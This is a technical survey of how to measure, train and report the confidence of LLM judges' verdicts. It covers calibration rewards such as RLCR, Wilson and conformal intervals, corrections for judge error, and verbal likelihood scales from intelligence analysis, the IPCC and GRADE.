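When the reward is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence, a right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model's chance of being right is p and it states exactly that, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward gives no incentive to sacrifice accuracy for calibration. With the squared error alone, the model could earn the best possible reward by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic score has a similar flaw even when combined with the point for a right answer, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

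These results are for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA. The classifier is a second model trained on labeled examples to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Method | Accuracy / ECE / AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy / ECE / AUROC, six new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
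| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, the task it trained on, and about halved it on new tasks. Its ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still high, and a team that relied on the HotpotQA figure would badly underestimate the calibration error elsewhere. Most of the gain came from the reward. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on new tasks, and its responses were 55% and 40% shorter. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reduced its ECE only to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on new tasks.

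In a second run, the researchers trained on math problems. ECE on new tasks was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with the right-or-wrong reward. Showing the model written examples before RLCR reduced the 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on the new tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

CogAlign, the method in *From Sampling to Cognition*, rewards the model for matching a target score. The target starts from the share of ten sampled answers that were right and adjusts for how the wrong ones vary. If all ten answers are the same wrong one, the target is 0.25 rather than 0. Li, He and colleagues want the score to reflect how firmly the model holds a belief, which differs from calibration. Average ECE over six tasks nevertheless fell from 25.4 to 6.4 points, and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. On the two tasks used for training, this target also gave better calibration than the plain share of right answers.

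Training a model to state its confidence can also change its answers. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues trained models only on confidence labels. The models began to write longer responses and check their own work when their confidence was low, though they had been shown no examples of checking. Calibration and accuracy improved, including on types of problems not seen in training.

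### A failed attempt on Gemma 3 4B

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one response the confidence it would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. Cacioli preregistered the method and a rule for when to stop. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but was right on 57.2%.

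Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set each question's target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. But 87% of those had a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. Training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 points, which met the registered criterion for stopping.

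In an unplanned step, Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same targets, shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. MMLU accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the model had also changed the way it wrote its answers, which makes that gain hard to interpret.

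Despite the title, the targets depend on whether the model's answers are correct, not on whether they agree. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers agree completely, but its target is 5%. Like the other training methods, this one therefore needs an answer key. For the same reason, agreement confidence without labels could not reach the AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for the ten samples.

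The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it scored at 5% and 77.1% of those it scored at 95%, so both scores were off by about 17 or 18 points. Recalibration could easily fix this by replacing the scores with 22% and 77%, but it could not undo the loss of accuracy on trivia, which was 7.5 points even without the filter. The positive result comes from a single training run on one small model, and Cacioli describes it as exploratory until someone repeats it with the method registered in advance.

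## Confidence intervals: what they cover and how they are built

The interval in the Danube record runs from 0.85 to 0.95, around a confidence score of 0.90. The coverage of an interval is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside it. The record doesn't specify which true value this is, and there are at least five candidates:

| What the interval should contain | Example | How to check it |
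|---|---|---|
| An average over many records | The judge's accuracy on all geography questions | Check a much larger sample |
| The accuracy of a group with similar scores | The share of right verdicts among those scored near 0.90 | Check more verdicts with such scores |
| The rating a person would give this response | A teacher's grade from 1 to 5 | Ask the teacher |
| The result of another run | The score the judge gives on a second try | Run the judge again |
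| The model's uncertainty about its own probability | "Somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95" | Impossible on a single item |

Patronus AI's *Confidence Intervals*, a documentation page from a company that sells evaluation software, describes an interval that appears in each record but is computed from up to 1,000 of the evaluator's most recent scores. An easy response and a doubtful one therefore get nearly the same interval. For yes/no checks, the interval gives a range for how often the evaluator returns a 1, not how often it is right. For a toxicity score, according to the page, 95% of raw scores should fall between 0.206 and 0.245. If the software builds both intervals the same way, that range is for the average score, and individual scores will vary much more.

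### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a judge's accuracy on all geography questions, in 95% of the samples a team might draw. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the quantity, according to someone's beliefs after seeing the evidence. A prediction interval is meant to contain a single future observation, such as the next teacher's grade. With enough data, a confidence interval shrinks to almost zero width, but a prediction interval stays at least as wide as the spread of the grades.

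An interval that a model writes is usually a credible interval, even if the prompt uses the term "confidence interval". Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for confidence intervals in *LLMs are Overconfident*, but note that the answers express the model's beliefs. A team can still test these intervals by counting how often they contain the true value.

Statisticians also use the term "confidence band" for a region around a whole curve, such as the line in a reliability diagram. The region has to contain the entire curve at once, so it is wider than separate intervals at each point.

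### The accuracy of records with similar scores

The group reading is the easiest to compute. Suppose a team checks n verdicts with similar confidence scores and finds that k are right. The Wilson interval for the group's true accuracy is:

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. In the earlier sample, 80 of the 100 verdicts scored at 0.9 were right, which gives:

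(81.92 ± 1.96 × √(16 + 0.96)) / 103.84 = 0.71 to 0.87

The judge's score of 0.9 lies above this range, which is good evidence that the judge is overconfident at that score. If the team had checked only 10 verdicts and found 8 right, the interval would run from 0.49 to 0.94. The judge might then be well calibrated or right only about half the time, and the interval would contain almost any boundary between "medium" and "high".

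The Wald interval, which has a simpler formula, is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n). For 8 out of 10 it runs from 0.55 to 1.05, though a share cannot exceed 1. For 10 out of 10 it has zero width at 1, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods for building confidence intervals in simulations. With fewer than 50 records and high accuracy, 95% Wald intervals often had coverage below 90%, and sometimes 60% or less. Wilson intervals had appropriate coverage. The basic bootstrap did about as badly as the Wald formula when accuracy was high. Patronus AI uses a bootstrap and will produce an interval from as few as two scores. If the two scores are equal, every random redraw is the same, so the interval has zero width.

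Wilson intervals from real evaluations can be wide. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that language models give, reports a rate of 8 in 35 for DeepSeek-V3 on one group of items, with an interval from 12.1% to 39.0%. The paper advises readers to use such rates only for ranking.

The Danube record's interval is 0.10 wide. A team needs roughly 140 checked verdicts with similar scores to get a Wilson interval that narrow at an accuracy of about 0.90. It needs more if the verdicts are related, for example because many concern the same document.

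### An interval around a single probability

A single verdict can't test an interval from 0.85 to 0.95, just as it can't confirm or refute a score of 0.90. The verdict is either right (1) or wrong (0), and neither number lies inside the interval. A right verdict is almost as likely if the probability is 0.85 as if it is 0.95.

People disagree about whether second-order probabilities, meaning probabilities of probabilities, are worth recording. Critics argue that they don't affect a single decision. If the judge thinks 0.85 and 0.95 are equally likely to be the right probability, the chance that its verdict is right is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.90. A team that reviews every verdict below 0.88 should treat this one the same as a plain 0.90. Epstein and colleagues take a similar view of beliefs that change from run to run. They want the model to report the average of those beliefs, because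 otherwise any narrow interval could be defended as what the model believed at the time.

The argument for confidence intervals is that they show how much a probability could change with more information. A judge might give a verdict a probability of 0.5 because experts are evenly split, in which case searching the web won't help. It might also give 0.5 because it has not looked up the length of the Volga, which one search could settle.

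Second-order uncertainty also affects how much the number of right verdicts in a batch can vary. If 100 verdicts each have an independent 0.90 chance of being right, between 84 and 96 of them will usually be right. If instead they all depend on one doubtful reading of the rubric, and their shared accuracy is either 0.80 or 1.00 with equal odds, the expected number of right verdicts is still 90, but the actual number will be either around 80 or exactly 100.

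*PICPIs* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a testable interval around a probability. Among all records whose scores fall inside the interval, the share that is correct must also fall inside it. For the Danube record, between 85% and 95% of all verdicts scored from 0.85 to 0.95 would have to be right.

Proving this takes a lot of data. The version of their method that carries a guarantee accepts an interval only if the observed share is at least this far from both ends:

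2 × √(ln(K²/δ) / n)

In this formula, n is the number of records in the interval, K is the number of steps in the method's scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the permitted chance of accepting any false interval. With steps of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the interval from 0.85 to 0.95 requires more than 14,000 records. The researchers' practical version omits the margin, so it loses the guarantee. Most of its intervals also held on new data, but those no wider than 0.03 failed more often.

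Even a valid interval of this kind describes the group better than it describes a single item. In one simulation, Yang and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew each item's true probability. Their intervals averaged 0.11 in width and contained that probability 79% of the time.

### The spread over repeated runs

If a judge marks the Danube answer incorrect in nine runs out of ten, the agreement confidence is 0.90 and its Wilson interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98. The interval estimates the share of "incorrect" verdicts in a very long series of runs. More runs would narrow it but could not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. A judge that gave the same wrong verdict in all of 1,000 runs would have an interval from 0.996 to 1.

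*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave AI agents invented datasets and asked them to estimate the effect of one variable on another, with a 95% interval. In one dataset the true effect was −0.121. Eight leading models analyzed it three times each, and all 24 intervals missed the true effect. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The models gave similar estimates because they had all used noisy measurements in a way that shrank the estimated effect toward zero.

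On another dataset, with a true effect of 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8's three runs disagreed, giving estimates of 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82. A wide spread is good evidence that something is wrong, but a narrow spread is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

### Intervals that models write

The easiest way to fill the interval field is to have the model generate the interval, but these intervals are usually too narrow. Epstein and colleagues built a test called FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The model returned a JSON object with a lower and an upper power of ten. Its 99% intervals contained the correct answer about 65% of the time.

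Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals had 63% coverage when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its range of plausible answers. That would explain why coverage stayed flat, but they present it as an assumption. Intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities came closer to the requested levels, with coverage of 85%, 89% and 90%.

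The main models in FermiEval were small even for 2025. They were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model that the paper calls Grok-3-mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another. Stronger models tested in 2026 also fell short of their stated coverage. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), 11 models searched older articles and then forecast numbers in the news, such as the year's silver shortage. Their 90% intervals contained the real figure 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro (the best), 75.3% for GPT-5.4, and 61.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 (the worst). For most models, coverage was above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 but below 65% when it was over 100,000.

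Their results also show that the prompt should state the confidence level. When the prompt asked for an interval without stating a level, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Coverage was far lower in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, without giving them any data. Across models and settings, 95% intervals contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models had higher coverage, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently improve coverage. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, it raised coverage for Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% but had no clear effect for GPT-5.1.

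Leban and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The agents could write and run code, yet their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% of the time overall, and 46% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. Of the intervals that missed, 72% were centered near the true effect but were too narrow. The typical one needed to be 2.7 times as wide.

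Nearly all the agents computed their intervals with standard formulas or a bootstrap. These methods usually account for chance differences between samples but not for errors in how the agent handled badly measured variables. That may be why coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% on the noisiest.

In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025), a Llama 3.2 11B judge predicted each response's score on a quality measure, with a 95% interval. On average, the intervals contained the actual score only about 44% of the time, even when the judge had been given scored examples. A statistical model that predicted the same scores from how much three sampled responses differed reached about 79%. The judge was small, so a current one may do better, but the results from stronger models give little reason to trust a current judge's intervals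 without testing them.

### How split conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction builds intervals with a guaranteed average coverage, however poor the model's estimates are. It needs a calibration set of labeled records, which in the common "split" version must be separate from any records used to train or tune the predictor.

Suppose a judge rates essays from 1 to 5, with decimals, and a teacher has graded nine of them. A team wants intervals that contain the teacher's grade 80% of the time.

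1. For each essay, the team takes the absolute difference between the judge's rating and the teacher's grade.
2. It sorts the differences: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.6.
3. It multiplies the number of essays plus one by the target coverage and rounds up. Here that is 10 × 0.80 = 8.
4. It takes the eighth-smallest difference, 0.9, as the margin.
5. When the judge rates a new essay 3.5, the interval is 3.5 ± 0.9, or 2.6 to 4.4.

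The guarantee comes from ranking the differences, of which there are ten once the teacher grades the new essay. If nothing sets the new essay apart, its difference is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list, so it has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the margin.

A small calibration set limits the coverage a team can target. For 90% coverage, the team would need the ninth difference, 1.6, and the interval would run from 1.9 to the top of the scale. For 95%, the team would need a tenth difference, which doesn't exist, so the only safe interval is the whole scale. A 95% target requires at least 19 labeled records.

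The same steps can correct intervals that a model has written. Epstein and colleagues measured how far each true answer fell outside or inside the model's interval, and used those distances to set a margin to add at both ends. This brought coverage on FermiEval close to the requested levels. Hobor and colleagues measured errors as multiples of the interval's width, so items with wider intervals got larger corrections. They describe the corrected intervals as 2 to 5 times as wide as the originals. But their formula extends the interval 2 to 5 original widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide.

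### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration records together with the new ones would not change their statistical pattern. A new judge model, a revised prompt or a harder batch of essays can break that assumption. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measures the resulting loss of coverage for models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of cases when the test data resembled the calibration data, but 69.0% after a shift. Giving more weight to the calibration records that resembled the new data raised coverage to 91.8%, but reduced the information in the 500 calibration records to that of 175.

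The guarantee also holds only on average over items, so 90% coverage overall could mean 99% on short essays and 81% on long ones. Yang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, without strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the target coverage for every individual item unless its intervals are too wide to be useful. A team can instead calibrate separately for each group it cares about, if it has enough labels for each.

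The coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration records and a 90% target, a team's actual coverage will usually be between 84% and 95%, depending on which records it drew.

An interval can have high coverage and still be too wide to be useful. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), conformal intervals for the gap between two groups contained the real gap in 98 of 100 cases. But they were about 0.94 wide, much larger than the gaps, so they could not show whether a gap was close to zero.

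The problem is worst for yes/no outcomes. In the earlier sample of 200 verdicts, a right verdict scored at 0.9 differs from its outcome by 0.1, and a wrong one differs by 0.9. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 181st-smallest difference, which is 0.9. The interval around a score of 0.9 therefore runs from 0 to 1, so it is certain to contain the outcome but gives no information about whether the verdict is right.

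The Winkler interval score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and it measures width and coverage together. Lower scores are better. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 2/α times how far the true value falls outside the interval, where α is the permitted share of misses. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. If a teacher gives an essay 4.5, an interval from 3 to 4 scores 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11, while an interval from 2.5 to 4.5 scores 2, its width, because it includes the teacher's score.

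### Conformal intervals for judge ratings

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied conformal prediction to judges that rate text from 1 to 5. They used the judge's token probabilities for each possible rating to predict the human rating, with a target of 90% coverage. They compared nine conformal methods and three judges, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing.

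The table shows two of the methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge. CQR, or conformalized quantile regression, estimates a low and a high rating for each response and then corrects both. Sheng and colleagues consider R2CCP the best compromise between width and coverage. The first four rows are qualities of news summaries, and the last two are sets of reasoning problems.

| Rated material | R2CCP: width / coverage | CQR: width / coverage |
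|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 0.69 / 90.9% | 1.15 / 94.2% |
| Fluency | 0.92 / 89.4% | 1.44 / 92.9% |
| Relevance | 1.97 / 89.7% | 2.09 / 90.9% |
| Coherence | 2.62 / 89.6% | 2.87 / 93.2% |
| GSM8K (math) | 2.15 / 85.1% | 3.53 / 95.7% |
| DROP (reading) | 2.43 / 84.7% | 3.82 / 96.7% |

The scale spans only 4 points, so an interval 3.82 points wide rules out almost no scores. Even the coherence intervals cover well over half the scale. Only the consistency and fluency intervals are narrow enough to separate good summaries from mediocre ones.

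An interval can be narrow even when the judge's ratings are inaccurate. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency ratings were off by almost 2 points on average, yet the intervals were less than 1 point wide. This is probably because people gave most summaries similar fluency ratings, so software that had seen some of those ratings could predict the rest without relying much on the judge's ratings.

Sheng and colleagues attribute the low coverage on reasoning problems to small datasets of about 200 items each, and coverage rose as they used more calibration data. But if the conditions of the guarantee held, coverage over many random splits would average at least 90% even with a small calibration set. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the way the methods estimate the endpoints. Many of the ratings that the intervals missed lay just outside them.

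That is why rounding the endpoints to possible ratings helped. If teachers give only whole numbers, the essay interval from 2.6 to 4.4 can shrink to 3 to 4 without losing any possible grade, or expand to 2 to 5, which adds two grades and can raise coverage but not lower it. Sheng and colleagues rounded to the ratings possible in each dataset. For the summaries, these were thirds of a point, because each label averaged three people's ratings. For GPT-4o mini with R2CCP, rounding raised coverage from 89.6% to 92.8% on coherence and from 84.7% to 89.2% on DROP, with almost no change in average width.

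The midpoint of the interval also estimated the human rating better than the judge's raw rating did. For fluency, using the midpoint cut the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. Most of that gain comes from correcting a consistent bias, since ranking the summaries by midpoint was only slightly better than ranking them by raw rating. The researchers warn against treating the midpoint as a statistical average or the interval as a classical confidence interval.

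*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), a follow-up, combines the intervals of several judges. This generally kept or improved coverage while the intervals stayed fairly narrow.

### Intervals for an average score

Many evaluations report only an average, such as the share of answers a judge marked correct. Even with perfect grading, this figure depends on which questions the test includes. Leban and colleagues graded answers with fixed rules instead of a judge model. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of about 34 yes/no tasks, with a Wilson interval from 83.6% to 99.2%.

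A judge adds systematic error, which the usual interval ignores. Suppose a judge marks 740 of 1,000 answers correct, giving a Wilson interval of 0.71 to 0.77, but it marks only 95% of correct answers as correct, along with 30% of incorrect ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction equivalent to the one given earlier for faulty labels. The corrected accuracy is (0.74 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 0.68, which lies outside the original interval. Judging more answers would narrow that interval, but it would still be centred near 0.74.

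The corrected figure needs a wider interval because the judge's two error rates are also estimates. If they come from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers that people checked, the usual large-sample approximation gives an interval from about 0.60 to 0.75, almost three times as wide as the original. Judging a million answers instead of 1,000 would narrow it only to 0.61 to 0.74, so the team would do better to check more answers by hand. The paper also proposes a way to divide the hand-checking between correct and incorrect answers to make the interval as narrow as possible.

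The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. If a judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.10, which makes any error in the share marked correct ten times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can also become unstable when the hand-checked set is small. In its biology tests, diagnostics could reveal that a comparison between models was unreliable but could not fully make up for a poor judge.

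## What low, medium and high mean

The word in a record's band field can be any of three things. A chosen label is a word that the judge picks itself. A computed label is one that software derives from the confidence score. An evidence label rates the quality of the evidence behind the score, not the score itself. Suppose a record contains this:

```json
{
  "verdict": "incorrect",
  "confidence": 0.55,
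  "band": "high"
}
```

If "high" is a computed label, the software has a bug or a very lenient rule. If it is a chosen label, the judge has probably contradicted itself. But if it is an evidence label, both values can be right. For example, the judge may have seen 200 expert verdicts, 110 of them "incorrect", on nearly identical responses. The chance that the next expert marks this response incorrect is then about 0.55, and the judge has good evidence for that figure.

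A field's name may not show which kind of label it holds. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game and predict the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given it. The field `predicted_rating_confidence_score` contains a word instead of a score, and the prompt defines it as evidence quality. "High" means an explicit rating or clear sentiment, "Medium" means mixed or limited cues, and "Low" means ambiguous text.

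Predictions marked "High" were more accurate than those marked "Medium". "High" predictions matched the fan's rating exactly 50.4% of the time and came within one point 81.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% and 47.3% for "Medium" predictions. GPT-4.1 never used "Low".

Clear evidence can still mislead. One fan explicitly rated two different things, writing "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2". GPT-4.1 predicted 2 and labeled the evidence "High", but the fan's rating was 10.

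### Kent's odds table

Intelligence analysts had trouble with vague probability words long before language models existed. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

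Kent and a colleague tried attaching odds to 11 phrases, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. They settled on five:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

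The table has gaps; for example, no phrase covers a probability of 15%. Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds the analysts could not estimate. An evaluation record can use a confidence of `null` for the same purpose, which is better than using 0.5 to mean only that the judge doesn't know.

### Separate scales for likelihood and evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for how well founded a finding is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define both. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, makes a similar distinction in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. These are the likelihood scales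 in the guidance note and in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of that directive:

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
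| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Adjacent ranges in ICD 203 share only an endpoint.

The IPCC rates confidence as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings by judgment, without a fixed formula. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". They also tell report authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

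The IPCC's previous assessment, in a passage reposted on martinhedberg.se, distinguishes confidence from likelihood. It says that authors can have high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to land heads. But the same passage defines "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. The 2010 guidance dropped such numbers from the confidence scale.

Under ICD 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because likelihood refers to an event and confidence refers to the basis for the judgment. The directive gives percentages for likelihood but doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, found that agencies used different criteria for confidence levels and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate".

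The two scales are also not fully independent. The same paper gives an invented example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, then states low confidence in that judgment. It calls this nonsensical, since weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. The IPCC avoids such combinations by asking authors to give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high. A team could similarly flag any record that has a score near 0 or 1 and a low evidence label.

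Medicine has a well-known scale for evidence alone, called GRADE, which rates how certain researchers can be about a treatment's effect. According to NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's health research council, randomized trials start at "high" and observational studies at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, or raise it for strengths. The meanings below follow BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, and the wording comes from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a review that uses GRADE.

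| Certainty | Distance between the true effect and the estimate | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very likely small | The treatment reduces the risk |
| Moderate | Probably small | It probably reduces the risk |
| Low | Might be large | It may reduce the risk |
| Very low | Probably large | The effects are very uncertain |

GRADE's levels describe how far an estimate might be from the truth, much as an interval does. An evidence label on a score of 0.55 can likewise show how much the score might change with more information. But GRADE's standard wording blurs the IPCC's distinction between likelihood and confidence in the evidence. "Probably reduces the risk" sounds like a statement about the odds that a treatment works, although "probably" reflects the quality of the evidence.

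Separate scales can also confuse readers when they share words. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points out that the IPCC uses "medium" for evidence, for agreement and for confidence. A record with "medium" in two fields would have the same problem, so it helps to use different words in each, such as "robust" for evidence and "high" for confidence.

### How people read the words

In an early survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave the odds they associated with various expressions. They largely agreed on "likely", "probable" and stronger phrases, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts, the same kind of gap Kent had found between writers and readers.

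Even one reader usually takes a phrase to cover a range of probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports the lower and upper probabilities that people gave for hedging phrases in seven languages. The bounds for English phrases averaged 0.39 and 0.61, a width of about 0.23. In Hindi the average width was 0.29. People also gave phrases that express high certainty lower probabilities in Japanese than in the other six languages. Most languages had ten or fewer annotators, so some of these differences may come from who the annotators were. Still, a team that collects labels in several languages should not assume that a translated "high" means the same thing.

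Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, describe the alternatives as precise values, ranges, phrases and combinations of these. Good evidence supports combining words with numbers. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the IPCC's terms on people in 24 countries, who took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the numerical range appeared beside each term, people's readings moved closer to the official definitions but still didn't fully match them.

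Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that many readers would miss a precise meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. A dashboard can partly meet that objection by showing "high (0.80 or above)" instead of "high". A definition in a separate glossary probably helps less, because readers have to look it up.

Another option is to replace the words with numbers or letters. According to the National Intelligence University, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried this in 1976, using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources. The agency later discontinued the pilot. Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat has had more success with numbers, according to a book review published by the CIA.

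### How language models use the words

A prompt can define each word for the model. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases with a probability range for each, and the model returns only the phrase. "Likely" means 60% to 70% in this prompt, 66% to 100% for the IPCC, and 55% to 80% in ICD 203. The three definitions overlap only between 66% and 70%. A model's training text probably includes all these uses, along with looser everyday ones, so if a prompt doesn't define "likely", the model could use the word in any of these ways.

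Other teams assign the numbers afterwards. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits responses into separate claims and uses a fixed table to convert a model's verbal confidence in each claim to a number. "Low" becomes 0.3, "medium" 0.5 and "high" 0.7. The table also converts "very low" to 0, "somewhat low" to 0.45, "somewhat high" to 0.65 and "very high" to 1.

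The paper attributes the table to an earlier 14-level scale, but the table has only seven levels, and the paper doesn't explain the values. The steps are uneven, with a gap of 0.05 between "somewhat high" and "high" but 0.30 between "high" and "very high". The two end labels represent complete certainty, so the Brier score gives the maximum penalty to any "very high" claim that is false.

The paper's best result for GPT-4o, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 on trivia questions, doesn't support the table, because the setting used there ignores the labels and counts only how often a claim recurs across sampled responses. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the setting for GPT-4o used only the labels, and ECE was 0.412. This comparison doesn't show that the table caused the error, because TruthfulQA is also harder for this purpose.

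No fixed table for converting labels to probabilities can suit every task. In the baseball predictions, converting "High" to 0.7 would overstate the probability of an exact match (50.4%) and understate the probability of coming within one point (81.5%). A team with checked records can instead replace each label with the share of verdicts with that label that were correct.

That replacement works on new material only if the model keeps using the label in the same way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models did this across 11 datasets with markers, which are hedging phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that". They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. A marker's value on a dataset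 is the average confidence in the sentences that contain it.

The values carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, where they differed from the model's confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On other datasets, the average difference was 0.12 to 0.29. The order of the markers was more stable. For 11 of the 13 models, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

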